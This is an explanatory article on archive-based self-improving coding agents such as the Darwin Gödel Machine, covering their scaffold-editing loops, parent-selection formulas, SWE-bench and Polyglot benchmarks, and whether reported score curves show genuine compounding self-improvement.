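# What Archive-Based Self-Improving Coding Agents Show About Compounding Capability Growth

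## How an archive-based self-improving agent works

An archive-based self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and can modify its own source code. It produces a changed copy of itself, which then takes a standard test of programming ability. Copies that still function go into an archive, and later copies start from those stored there. A run is one complete search of this kind, from the first agent to the last copy. Several research groups have built such systems since 2025. A prominent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). In the paper of the same name, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a run in which the best score on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Some authors see such a rise as an early form of AI that improves itself at a growing pace. How far the scores support that view depends a good deal on which parts of the system change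 during a run and which stay fixed.

### The model, the scaffold and the test

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program. An agent is such a model plus the software around it, the scaffold: the instructions (prompts) that precede a task, the tools the model can call, some form of memory, and the control flow that fixes what happens in which order. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent at step t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, and Σₜ for the scaffold. An agent can improve through either half. In the DGM and its relatives only the scaffold changes:

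θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, while Σₜ₊₁ is an edited version of Σₜ.

A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same throughout a run. A self-modification is an edit an agent makes to its own scaffold.

Changing the code around a model can help a lot even when the model itself stays the same. For example, the DGM's first agent has a file editor that can only show or overwrite a whole file. To correct one line in a 2,000-line file, the model has to reproduce the other 1,999 lines without a mistake. Giving the same model a tool that replaces one string with another eliminates the errors it would make copying the unchanged lines.

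To find out whether an edit helped, the system needs a coding benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic scoring. The most important one in this literature is SWE-bench, whose tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers host code and report faults in it. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent receives a code repository and the text of an issue, typically a bug report, and has to return a patch that resolves it. Two groups of tests then check the patch. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests check whether the issue is resolved, and the PASS_TO_PASS tests check that the patch has not broken something that worked before (Dataconomy, 2024). A task counts as solved only if the patch passes both groups, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

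The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, some of them unfair because the issue text was too vague or the tests rejected correct patches. In August 2024 OpenAI released a cleaned subset of 500, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable measure. Three annotators reviewed each sample, and more than two-thirds were filtered out, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were faulty, and its current page, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed". These faults do less harm to a comparison between two versions of one agent than to a claim about how good either version is, because a task whose tests reject good patches lowers the score of every agent in a run alike.

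SWE-bench Pro, which some newer work uses, keeps the format and the way of scoring but has longer and harder tasks.

Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes Polyglot as 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a site for learning to program, spread over C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Most require writing a solution from scratch in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench task may require changes to several files in a large project. On the public leaderboard, a model gets two attempts and sees the test results after the first. Zhang and colleagues give their agents one attempt and never show them the official test results, so DGM and leaderboard scores on Polyglot are not directly comparable.

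A benchmark score always depends on both the model and the scaffold. SWE-bench therefore has two views of its Verified set. The full leaderboard compares whole systems of any design. The other view, now the default, runs every model in the same small scaffold, so that differences in score come from the models. A self-improving agent reverses this experiment by keeping the model fixed and measuring how the score changes as the scaffold changes.

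### From proof to testing

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1966), in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, explained that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would also surpass them at designing machines. He offered no algorithm, but Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described one on paper. His program contains a proof searcher, which works through pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The program then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher. Because leaving the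 code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, the machine does not simply accept the first small gain. However, it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, which is a serious limitation when time and memory are limited. This makes the method impractical for a coding agent built on a language model. Nobody can prove that, say, a tool for running tests will help, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, that depends on how the model was trained and on the rest of the setup. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the proof but kept the self-reference, so their agent changes its own code and the result is scored on a benchmark. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account from Sakana AI, where part of the team works, likens this to Darwinian evolution, which also tries out variants without first proving that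 they help.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run begins with one deliberately simple agent. It has a command line, the crude file editor described above, and a single prompt that gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and instructions for running the project's tests. The DGM then makes 80 new agents, two at a time in the SWE-bench experiment and four at a time in the Polyglot one.

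The system starts each iteration by picking a parent agent at random from the archive, with odds that depend on each agent's score and past use. In the first round, the initial agent is the only one in the archive, so it is the parent.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's source code and the record of the failed task: the log of what the parent did, the issue, the patch it submitted, and the official tests and their results. Its task is to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not tied to the particular issue or repository, and to write it as a GitHub issue that a software engineer could implement. Because o1 sees the official tests, answers could leak through its proposal into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked logs and modifications by hand and report no sign of this.

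The parent then receives this proposal as an ordinary problem statement and patches its own repository to implement it. Both experiments use Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in 2024, for this step. The result is a child, which is the parent's code with one feature added or altered. In the successful lineages, the changes include letting the agent view a file by line ranges and replace a string instead of the whole file. They also include having the agent make several attempts and using a model to pick the best, or feeding a record of earlier attempts into the next one.

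The pseudocode for this step is a single line, and it is worth a look:

c ← p.modify(p)

In c ← p.modify(p), the parent p is both the agent being modified and the agent that writes the modification. If the child c later becomes a parent, it will do its own editing, with any better tools it has acquired. Zhang and colleagues also ran a control with c ← g₀.modify(p) instead, where g₀ is the initial agent. The control still searches, tests and keeps an archive, but it lacks the DGM's recursion because g₀ writes every modification.

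The child agent is then tested. On SWE-bench, running every child on all 500 tasks would cost too much, so testing is done in stages.

| Stage | New tasks | Total so far | Which agents take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | every child |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | children that show they can still edit a codebase |
| 3 | 140 | 200 | children above 40% on the first 60 that also rank in the archive's top two |

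The first ten tasks are meant mainly to catch broken agents. The 40% threshold is a rule of thumb that Zhang and colleagues set after seeing how much scores varied in trial runs. The rule is simpler on Polyglot, where an agent that solves more than 40% of its first ten tasks goes on to a set of 50.

These are the search tasks, whose results guide the run, unlike those of held-out tasks. All ten of the first-stage tasks on SWE-bench concern Django, a framework for building websites, and the next fifty are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A child can therefore reach stage three based on 60 tasks from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. Because of the staging, some scores in an archive are based on 60 tasks and others on 200, but the lottery for parents treats them alike.

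The last step is to decide whether the child enters the archive. It enters if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it performs worse than its parent or any other agent. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of 80 children (51.3%) qualified. The DGM discarded the others because an agent that cannot edit code cannot modify itself.

The system keeps mediocre agents partly because it has given up proof. Schmidhuber's machine uses proof to weigh a rewrite against all the rewrites it might find later. A system that relies on test results cannot do this, and if it always built on its latest or best version, it could get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes things worse although a much better design exists further away. The archive lets it go back and build on earlier agents instead. In the SWE-bench run, the line of descent that led to the best agent twice passed through a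 child that scored below its parent, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded the first of these children and ended the line there. The curve that papers usually plot hides such dips because it shows the running best, the highest score that any agent in the archive has reached so far.

### Choosing a parent

The lottery deserves exact treatment, because it decides where the effort of a run goes. Let α be an agent's score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and n the number of its children that can edit code. Zhang and colleagues compute three quantities for each agent:

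s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

w = s × h

The probability of choosing an agent is its weight w divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, because their children could not score higher on that benchmark. The draws are with replacement, so one agent can have two children in the same round.

The first expression is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. Its steepness is 10 and its midpoint is 0.5, so an agent that scores 50% gets 0.5. The second expression is a bonus for agents that the search has explored little so far.

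An archive might hold two agents, one that solves half its tasks and already has four working children, and another that solves a fifth of its tasks and has none.

| Score | Working children | s | h | w | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.32 |

On score alone, the agent at 50% would be more than ten times as likely to be chosen as a parent as the agent at 20%. Its four children reduce that advantage to about two to one. With ten working children, its weight would fall to 0.045, and the agent at 20% would become the more likely parent. The number of weaker agents also matters. If the archive held ten childless agents at 20% and the agent at 50% with four children, the chance of choosing the best agent as the next parent would be about 17%. As an archive fills with middling agents, the search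 spreads out, whether or not that is useful at that point.

In the formula, n counts only working children. An agent whose children were all broken therefore keeps its full bonus in the lottery, as if it were unexplored, even though a string of broken children is fair evidence that it is a poor starting point.

The sigmoid also separates agents sharply at low scores and hardly at all at high ones. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies s by 2.5, going from 50% to 60% multiplies it by less than 1.5, and going from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.03. These settings make sense for a run that starts at 20% and ends at 50%, because early gains make an agent much more likely to be chosen as a parent, and the effect weakens as scores near the midpoint. But an agent built on a stronger model might start at 80%, where the same settings would leave the choice of parent almost entirely to the count of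 children. In the DGM, a person would have to choose new settings.

### What the loop cannot change

Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite every part of its software, including the part that searches for rewrites. The DGM modifies only the agent's code, which in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository (2025) consists of one file for the main logic and a folder of tools. It does not modify the search, which is run by a separate program, DGM_outer.py, that chooses parents, assigns the tests and keeps the archive.

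The three models also stay the same throughout a run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) edits code in both experiments and takes the SWE-bench tests, OpenAI's o3-mini takes the Polyglot tests, and o1 writes the proposals. An agent can improve only by calling its model more often, giving it better-chosen text or checking its output more carefully. In principle, an agent that edits Python could also edit the script that trains a model, and Zhang and colleagues say they envisage this as part of their framework. They left it out because training a model takes a lot of computing power and adds a lot of complexity.

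The agent also cannot change the selection rule or the archive rules, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work. However skilled it becomes at editing code, it cannot decide that a branch is a dead end, ask for more tests of a promising child, or change the constants 10 and 0.5 in the selection formula.

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules for solving problems. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and weeded out the rules that led nowhere. In the DGM, a benchmark's automatic tests replace the user's judgment, so a run can continue without a person watching every step. But people chose the tasks beforehand, and the tasks do not get harder as the agents improve. Zhang and colleagues mention letting tasks and agents evolve together, but did not try it. Throughout a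 run, then, "better" means solving more of the same few dozen problems. A change that would help with other work, including modifying agents, raises an agent's score only if it also helps with those problems.

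## What compounding growth would mean

When the best score in a run climbs from 20% to 50%, a reader may take the curve to support any of four claims:

1. Improvement: the final agent is better than the initial one.
2. Accumulation: later gains built on earlier ones.
3. Recursion: the improved agents made the later modifications themselves.
4. Compounding: earlier gains made later gains larger, or cheaper for the same size.

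The "explosion" that Good described requires compounding. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives a similar list for the whole literature on self-improving AI and adds repeatability, which is whether a second run would also produce gains. A system can satisfy one of these claims and fail the next, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Where each claim stops

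An agent can improve without accumulating changes. If the initial agent writes 80 separate modifications of itself and a researcher keeps the best child, that child may well beat its parent. But it is still one edit away from the initial agent, like the other 79, and it contains one new feature. None of the modifications builds on another, so the result would be the same if the agent wrote all 80 at once.

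AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is a real case of accumulation without recursion. The system rewrites a research agent, meaning an agent that improves programs against a numerical target. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the first at step 2 and the last at step 85. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the next step edited, and the research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. But a separate agent, which the company Weco had developed over two years, wrote all 99 proposals, and that agent did not change. The DGM's control, in which the initial agent writes every modification, has the same structure. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without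 recursion.

Recursion in turn does not guarantee compounding, or even improvement. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program, the improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then had the improver work on its own source code, and repeated this with each result:

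Iₜ ← Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here I is the improver, L is a frozen language model, and û measures how much an improver helps on a set of programming problems. Iₜ₋₁ appears twice because it both makes the edit and is the text being edited, like p in the DGM's p.modify(p). The test problem was to infer a hidden rule from examples, some of which were mislabelled. With the same recursion, the average result rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

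An agent's score can also rise through recursion without compounding. Suppose an agent in a DGM run adds a feature that makes Django's test output easier to read. Its score rises because many of the search tasks come from Django, and it then writes the next modification. Its own repository is not a Django project, so the feature doesn't help with that edit. The next modification is no better and no cheaper than it would have been without the feature.

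*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) calls what compounding growth requires "recursive gain". A system achieves it if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources and information. The condition on resources matters because progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work. For example, a laboratory that doubled its computing budget each month might see its scores rise faster and faster even if the system making the improvements never changed.

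Authors mean different things by "recursive", which makes their claims hard to compare. Srikanth and colleagues apply the word to a loop that edits its own latest output. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it by whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement comes about. Sunehag calls self-improvement recursive only if each successor in a sequence of systems makes further improvements more efficiently than the one before. The AIDE² run meets only the weakest of these definitions.

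### A running best rises without feedback

The running best can never fall, so it tends to rise even if no agent passes anything on to another. Suppose again that one initial agent is modified 80 separate times, and that the children's true scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best of 10 such draws lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.87, the best of 40 about 2.16, and the best of 80 about 2.43. The running best would therefore average about 45% after ten children and 54% after eighty, simply because there were more draws.

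Such a run would also seem to have breakthroughs. Each of the first i draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the i-th draw sets a new record with probability 1/i. Chen and colleagues use this to calculate how many changes a loop would accept, on average, if it scored the initial system and N proposals that were no better than it. The answer is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N+1), which comes to 4.2 for 99 proposals and about 4 for 80. In their version, the scores differ only because of noise, so the apparent improvement isn't real. In the version above, the best child really is better, but the four steps on the chart still show no accumulation, recursion or compounding.

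In this kind of search, each doubling of the number of draws adds less than the one before (0.33, then 0.29, then 0.27 standard deviations), so the expected curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Steady or accelerating growth over a long run would therefore count against pure sampling as the explanation, but it would not yet show that the improver had become better.

### A fixed improver and a compounding one

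Two simple models show how far apart accumulation and compounding end up, and how long that takes. In the first model a fixed improver adds 1 unit of capability at every step. In the other, the improver adds 1 unit plus 5% of all the units gained so far:

x₀ = 0, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 1 + 0.05xₜ

This has the solution xₜ = 20(1.05ᵗ − 1).

| Steps | Fixed improver | Compounding improver |
| --- | --- | --- |
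| 10 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 33.1 |
| 40 | 40 | 120.8 |
| 80 | 80 | 971 |

After 80 steps, the compounding improver has gained twelve times as much as the fixed one, but after ten steps it has gained only about a quarter more. Even that gap may not distinguish them, because nobody knows in advance how much a fixed improver adds per step, and one that adds 1.26 units would also reach 12.6 after ten steps. Only the shape of the curve would then differ. At step 5, the compounding improver has gained 5.5 units and this fixed one 6.3, a difference of 6% of the total gain. For a run that gains 30 percentage points, this is less than two points, or fewer than four tasks out of 200.

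The steps in this model are also generations rather than individual agents, because an agent can inherit only from its ancestors. The DGM makes its 80 agents in batches of two or four, so no line of descent can be longer than 40 generations on SWE-bench or 20 on Polyglot. Real lines are probably much shorter, because random selection of parents spreads the search over many branches. A run of 80 agents therefore belongs well above the bottom row of the table.

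Even a short run can reveal strong compounding. If the feedback were 50% per step instead of 5%, the compounding improver would reach 113 units after ten steps, which even a crude benchmark would detect. A straight line over ten generations is therefore good evidence against strong compounding but very weak evidence against 5% compounding, which would still make an enormous difference later.

If each unit gained in the model also made the next unit harder to get by the same 5%, the two effects would cancel and the curve would be straight, even though the improver kept getting better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this balance in AI research as a ratio: the boost that a small gain gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains amplify themselves if the ratio is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. (The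 returns parameter r, the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles, depends on a similar balance.) In the basic model, more computing power or staff speeds up progress without changing the ratio, and a system only just above 1 amplifies so slowly at first that its growth looks ordinary. Burtsev concludes that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

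### The shape depends on the scale

Whether a curve accelerates also depends on the units of its vertical axis. Suppose an agent's score rises from 20% to 50% in the first half of a run and from 50% to 80% in the second.

| Measure of progress | 20% to 50% | 50% to 80% | Apparent trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points gained | 30 | 30 | steady |
| Increase in log-odds | 1.39 | 1.39 | steady |
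| Factor by which successes grow | 2.5 | 1.6 | slowing |
| Factor by which failures shrink | 1.6 | 2.5 | accelerating |

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. If one step in log-odds raises a score from 50% to 80%, the next equal step raises it to about 94%, and the one after that to about 98.5%. Steady progress in log-odds therefore looks like levelling off on a chart of percentage scores.

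A benchmark score capped at 100% cannot grow exponentially for long. A score that started at 20% and rose by 5% of its current value at each step would reach 100% after 33 steps. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a similar general result, that self-modification has diminishing returns if quality has an upper limit and the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. A flattening benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence against compounding in the capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

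Chen and colleagues note that a change of scale can preserve the ranking of systems and still alter the differences between them. Compounding is a claim about differences, so anyone who asserts it needs a reason to prefer one scale. Burtsev proposes the logarithm of the fall in the lowest cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. This scale does not stop at 100%, and every halving of the cost counts the same. But it does not show whether the second halving was as hard to achieve as the first, and without knowing that, we cannot say whether the improver got better.

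### Swapping the improvers

Most of these problems arise from comparing gains that different improvers made on different agents. In a swap test, a researcher avoids this by taking an early improver and a late one from the same run, giving both the same starting agent and budget, and comparing the agents they produce.

In the DGM's notation, an ordinary run executes only p.modify(p), so each agent p modifies only its own code. A swap test has the initial agent g₀ and a late agent gₜ modify the same starting point s, by executing g₀.modify(s) and gₜ.modify(s). This is feasible because modifying s is, for a coding agent, a programming task like any other, in a different repository.

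These made-up numbers illustrate what we can learn from the swap. Each cell shows how many percentage points an improver adds to a starting agent within a fixed budget.

| | Early agent as start | Late agent as start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early improver | 10 | 2 |
| Late improver | 15 | 4 |

The late improver produces larger gains than the early one from either starting point, but the late agent is harder to improve. The run includes only the gains of 10 and 4, so its curve flattens and the system seems to be losing its ability to improve itself.

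A later improver can also appear better than an earlier one when the two are equally good. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that both score zero, where any improver would gain 0.1 on the first and 0.8 on the second. If the early improver works on the first system and the late improver on the second, the late one appears better by 0.7. A fair comparison therefore requires giving both improvers the identical agent, not just agents with equal scores. Chen and colleagues also prove that, when a system's state fully determines its improver, no number of ordinary runs can separate the improver's effect from the system's.

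The swap also makes the scale problem much less serious. When children have a common start, percentage points and log-odds always rank any two of them in the same order, so the choice of scale matters only for measuring how much better one is than the other.

Tokens or money are a fairer measure of the budget than the number of edits. A late agent may make five attempts at every edit, so two agents with the same number of edits could differ fivefold in the resources they use.

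The choice of starting agent matters too. If s is the initial agent of the same run, the late improver may just copy features from its own code into s. This would be a real gain for s, but it would not show that the improver has become better at finding new features. Chen and colleagues refused to count one study as a proper swap for a related reason, because the later system brought parts of solutions into the new tasks. An agent from outside the run would be a safer starting point.

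A single swap can show that the improver got better between two moments. But the improver might have gained one useful tool early and nothing since, in which case every later improver would beat the first by the same margin. As evidence of compounding, Chen and colleagues ask for repeated swaps over a stated period in which the advantage of later improvers grows, along with a record of the total cost. For example, researchers could give the improvers from steps 0, 20, 40 and 80 the same agent to work on.

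The DGM's control run compares a whole run in which the improver changes with one in which it stays fixed, so it measures the effect of letting the improver change over a run. It does not replace a direct comparison of an early and a late improver under the same conditions, because the two runs soon contain different agents.

Few researchers have made that comparison. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim a better improver. Twenty-three of the 26 report some related comparison, but only four used identical starting points and equal budgets. Another three used identical starting points but did not state that the budgets were equal. The exact count depends on judgment, because two independent codings agreed on the type of comparison in only 81% of cases. Srikanth and colleagues, who do not claim a better improver,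 also ran a swap test and called the result inconclusive.

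## The improvement curves that have been reported

Few groups have run swap tests, so the evidence for self-improving agents consists mainly of curves showing an agent's benchmark scores before, during and after a run. Most of this evidence comes from eight systems that appeared between April 2025 and November 2026. These systems differ in models, tasks and starting agents as much as in method, so their headline scores mean little without those settings.

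### How the systems differ

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) came first. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) keep an archive of agents, and the one with the highest utility so far always writes the next version, rather than a parent drawn at random. Half of the utility comes from the benchmark score and a quarter each from low cost and short running time. A task that runs past five minutes earns only half credit. SICA was tested on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, and two small custom tests of file editing and code navigation.

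The Darwin Gödel Machine followed in May 2025. Besides the SWE-bench run, Zhang and colleagues ran it on Polyglot, where the best agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. They then tested the first and best agents on all of Polyglot. The first scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (HGM; Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) drops the DGM's fixed schedule of tests. At each step, the HGM either creates another agent or runs an existing one on one more task, so a child that fails its first few tasks stops using up the budget. The HGM also picks parents by how well their descendants score.

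In the DGM, a parent works only from its own failures, and a useful tool found in one branch of the archive never reaches another. GEA, the system in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), selects two parents at a time, shows each the patches and logs of both, and produces two children from the pair. It ranks candidates by α × √nov, where α is the agent's score and nov measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of its four most similar neighbours.

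Meta and several universities released the next system in March 2026 and revised the paper in November. In the DGM, o1 decides what to change by following fixed instructions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this step part of the code an agent may edit. They otherwise copied the DGM's Polyglot settings but ran the search five times.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that change how a search uses its evidence. The Mendel Gödel Machine (August 2026) reuses the records and results of one line of descent in others, much as GEA does within a group. SIFT (September 2026) has a language model compare and rank candidate patches so that fewer benchmark tests are needed. In Ren and colleagues' imitation of SIFT's ranking method, a language model judges patches in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry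 model turns the results into a ranking. It gives each patch a strength s and sets the chance that patch i beats patch j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Ren and colleagues' system, ELITE, has no archive and runs no benchmark tasks during the search. In each generation, the agent proposes seven changes to itself and implements each separately, starting from the same parent. It then reads the seven results and reimplements the compatible ideas in a single successor. Automatic checks test only whether the successor still works. For comparison, Ren and colleagues reran the DGM and the HGM from the same starting agent, with the same models, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

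| System | Model that solves the tasks | Tasks behind the scores | Length of search | Runs | First score | Last score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with o3-mini for reasoning | 50 Verified | 15 iterations | 1 | 17% | 53% |
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | up to 200 Verified | 80 iterations | 1 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| DGM | o3-mini | 50 Polyglot | 80 iterations | 1 | 14.0% | 38.0% |
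| DGM, same agents | o3-mini | full Polyglot | – | 1 | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| HGM | GPT-5 mini | 60 Verified | 800 task attempts | * | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| HGM | GPT-5 mini | 500 Verified | 8,000 task attempts | * | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| HGM | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Polyglot | 800 task attempts | * | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| GEA | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 30 iterations, 60 agents | * | 20.0% | 71.0% |
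| GEA | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | 20 iterations, 40 agents | * | 38.2% | 88.3% |
| Hyperagents | as in the DGM | 50 Polyglot | 80 iterations | 5 | 14.0% | 34.0% |
| Hyperagents, same agents | as in the DGM | full Polyglot | – | 5 | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| DGM, rerun | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 Pro | 810 task attempts | 3 | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| HGM, rerun | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 Pro | 800 task attempts | 3 | 60.0% | 88.3% |
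| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 Pro, after the search only | 10 generations | 3 | 60.0% | 85.6% |

An asterisk marks results with only one score per method and no spread between runs. The last scores are medians for Hyperagents and means for the three systems on SWE-bench Pro. SICA's 53% is the score of the agent from iteration 14; the next agent scored 51%.

Some of these percentages are hard to reconcile with the number of tasks. SICA's 17% cannot be a plain count out of 50 tasks, because it would equal 8.5 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GEA's 71.0% fits 355 of 500 tasks. But the 56.7% that Weng and colleagues report for their own DGM run fits no whole number out of 500, though it fits 34 of 60. On Polyglot, GEA's last score fits 53 of 60 tasks, while its first fits 86 of the full 225 and no whole number out of 60. Averaging over several runs could also produce such figures. If the scores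 were not averaged, GEA's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench and its improvement on Polyglot both come from comparing scores on different sets of tasks.

Four groups have now run the DGM or a close copy of it on some version of SWE-bench, and the gains vary widely:

| Who ran it | First score | Last score | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 40.0% | 53.3% | 13.3 |
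| Weng and colleagues | 20.0% | 56.7% | 36.7 |
| Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek | 60.0% | 86.7% | 26.7 |
| Ren and colleagues, Qwen-3.7-Plus | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 |

The DGM's 30-point gain was measured with one model, one starting agent and one set of tasks. Which run gained more also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the DeepSeek rerun gained slightly more (1.47) than the original run (1.39).

The differences between methods are much smaller than these. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on 60 tasks, every method started from an agent that solved 24. The HGM's best agent solved 34, the DGM's 32 and SICA's 30, although SICA had repeated errors after 360 of its 800 task attempts. In the DeepSeek reruns, the three DGM runs ended between 85.0% and 88.3% and the three HGM runs between 86.7% and 90.0%. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the DGM scored higher than the HGM, 50.0% to 48.3% in one run each, while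 ELITE averaged 45.6% over three runs. ELITE never used benchmark results, whereas the DGM and the HGM made about 800 task attempts each, yet it came within three points of both with DeepSeek and within about four and a half with Qwen.

### The shape of the curves

Zhang and colleagues plot three lines for the DGM's SWE-bench run. The running best climbs in steps, as any running best does. A lower line shows the average score of all the agents that can still edit code. The third line follows the ancestors of the winning agent and has the two dips, at iterations 4 and 56.

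The winning agent descends from the one at the second dip, iteration 56, so it must have appeared in the last 24 of the 80 iterations. The best score was therefore still rising late in the run. A large share of the later successes descend from agent 24, which Zhang and colleagues name as a key innovation. A search that gets much of its progress from one lucky edit could turn out quite differently if someone ran it again.

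Robeyns and colleagues report the SWE-bench score of every version of SICA. From iteration 0 to iteration 15, the scores are 17, 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51%. The best score so far rises at iterations 3, 4, 9 and 14, gaining 21 points in the first four iterations and 15 in the next ten. The individual scores are much less steady, with eight of the fifteen new versions scoring below the version numbered just before them and iteration 13 falling back to 27%.

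The record at iteration 9 coincides with a tool that parses the code to find where a function or variable is defined. Robeyns and colleagues credit this tool with gains on other tasks as well. But a gain on one benchmark can come with a drop on another. At iteration 4, the SWE-bench score rose from 22% to 38%, while the LiveCodeBench score fell from 64% to 54%, its lowest point in the run. The LiveCodeBench score ended at 71%, only six points above its starting score.

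Robeyns and colleagues also ran SICA on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), where its average score started at 76% and improved little. Its reasoning component, o3-mini, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA without a scaffold. The main agent often just passed the question on to o3-mini, and they suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

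GEA's curve, by contrast, rises fastest in the middle and late stages. Weng and colleagues suggest that the archive had by then collected enough different ideas to combine. A simpler possible explanation is that the model changed. For the first 20 iterations on SWE-bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the modifications and solved the tasks. For the last ten, Weng and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model that would have cost too much to run throughout. The model was frozen within each part of the run but changed between them, so the scaffold alone cannot be credited with the rise from 20.0% to 71.0%. Weng and colleagues made the same switch two-thirds of the way through their DGM run, so the switch does not by itself explain why GEA finished ahead.

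Weng and colleagues also report that the 71.0% agent took eight iterations and 9,663 added lines of code, and that the best Polyglot agent took four iterations and 8,677 lines. These iterations are presumably steps in each agent's line of descent, since the full runs lasted 30 and 20 iterations respectively. If so, a curve with 60 agents on its horizontal axis covers about eight generations over which gains could have compounded.

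The most revealing curve comes from ELITE, in which Ren and colleagues tested the intermediate agents from one of the DeepSeek runs after it had finished. The starting agent solved 60.0% of the Pro tasks, and five accepted successors raised the score to 86.7%. The first of them solved 81.7%, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the gain. The next four added the rest, although two of them were setbacks.

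Ren and colleagues also tested the seven separate children from that step. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh broke down, scoring 3.3%. Each of the six contained a single focused change to the starting agent, and even the weakest gained almost 17 points. The starting agent, which came from the DGM, was evidently so easy to improve that nearly any sensible edit produced most of the rise. This also helps explain how the DGM could gain 26.7 points on these tasks in far fewer steps than the original 80. Ren and colleagues' figures for speed and running time imply that it made about 25 self-modifications per run.

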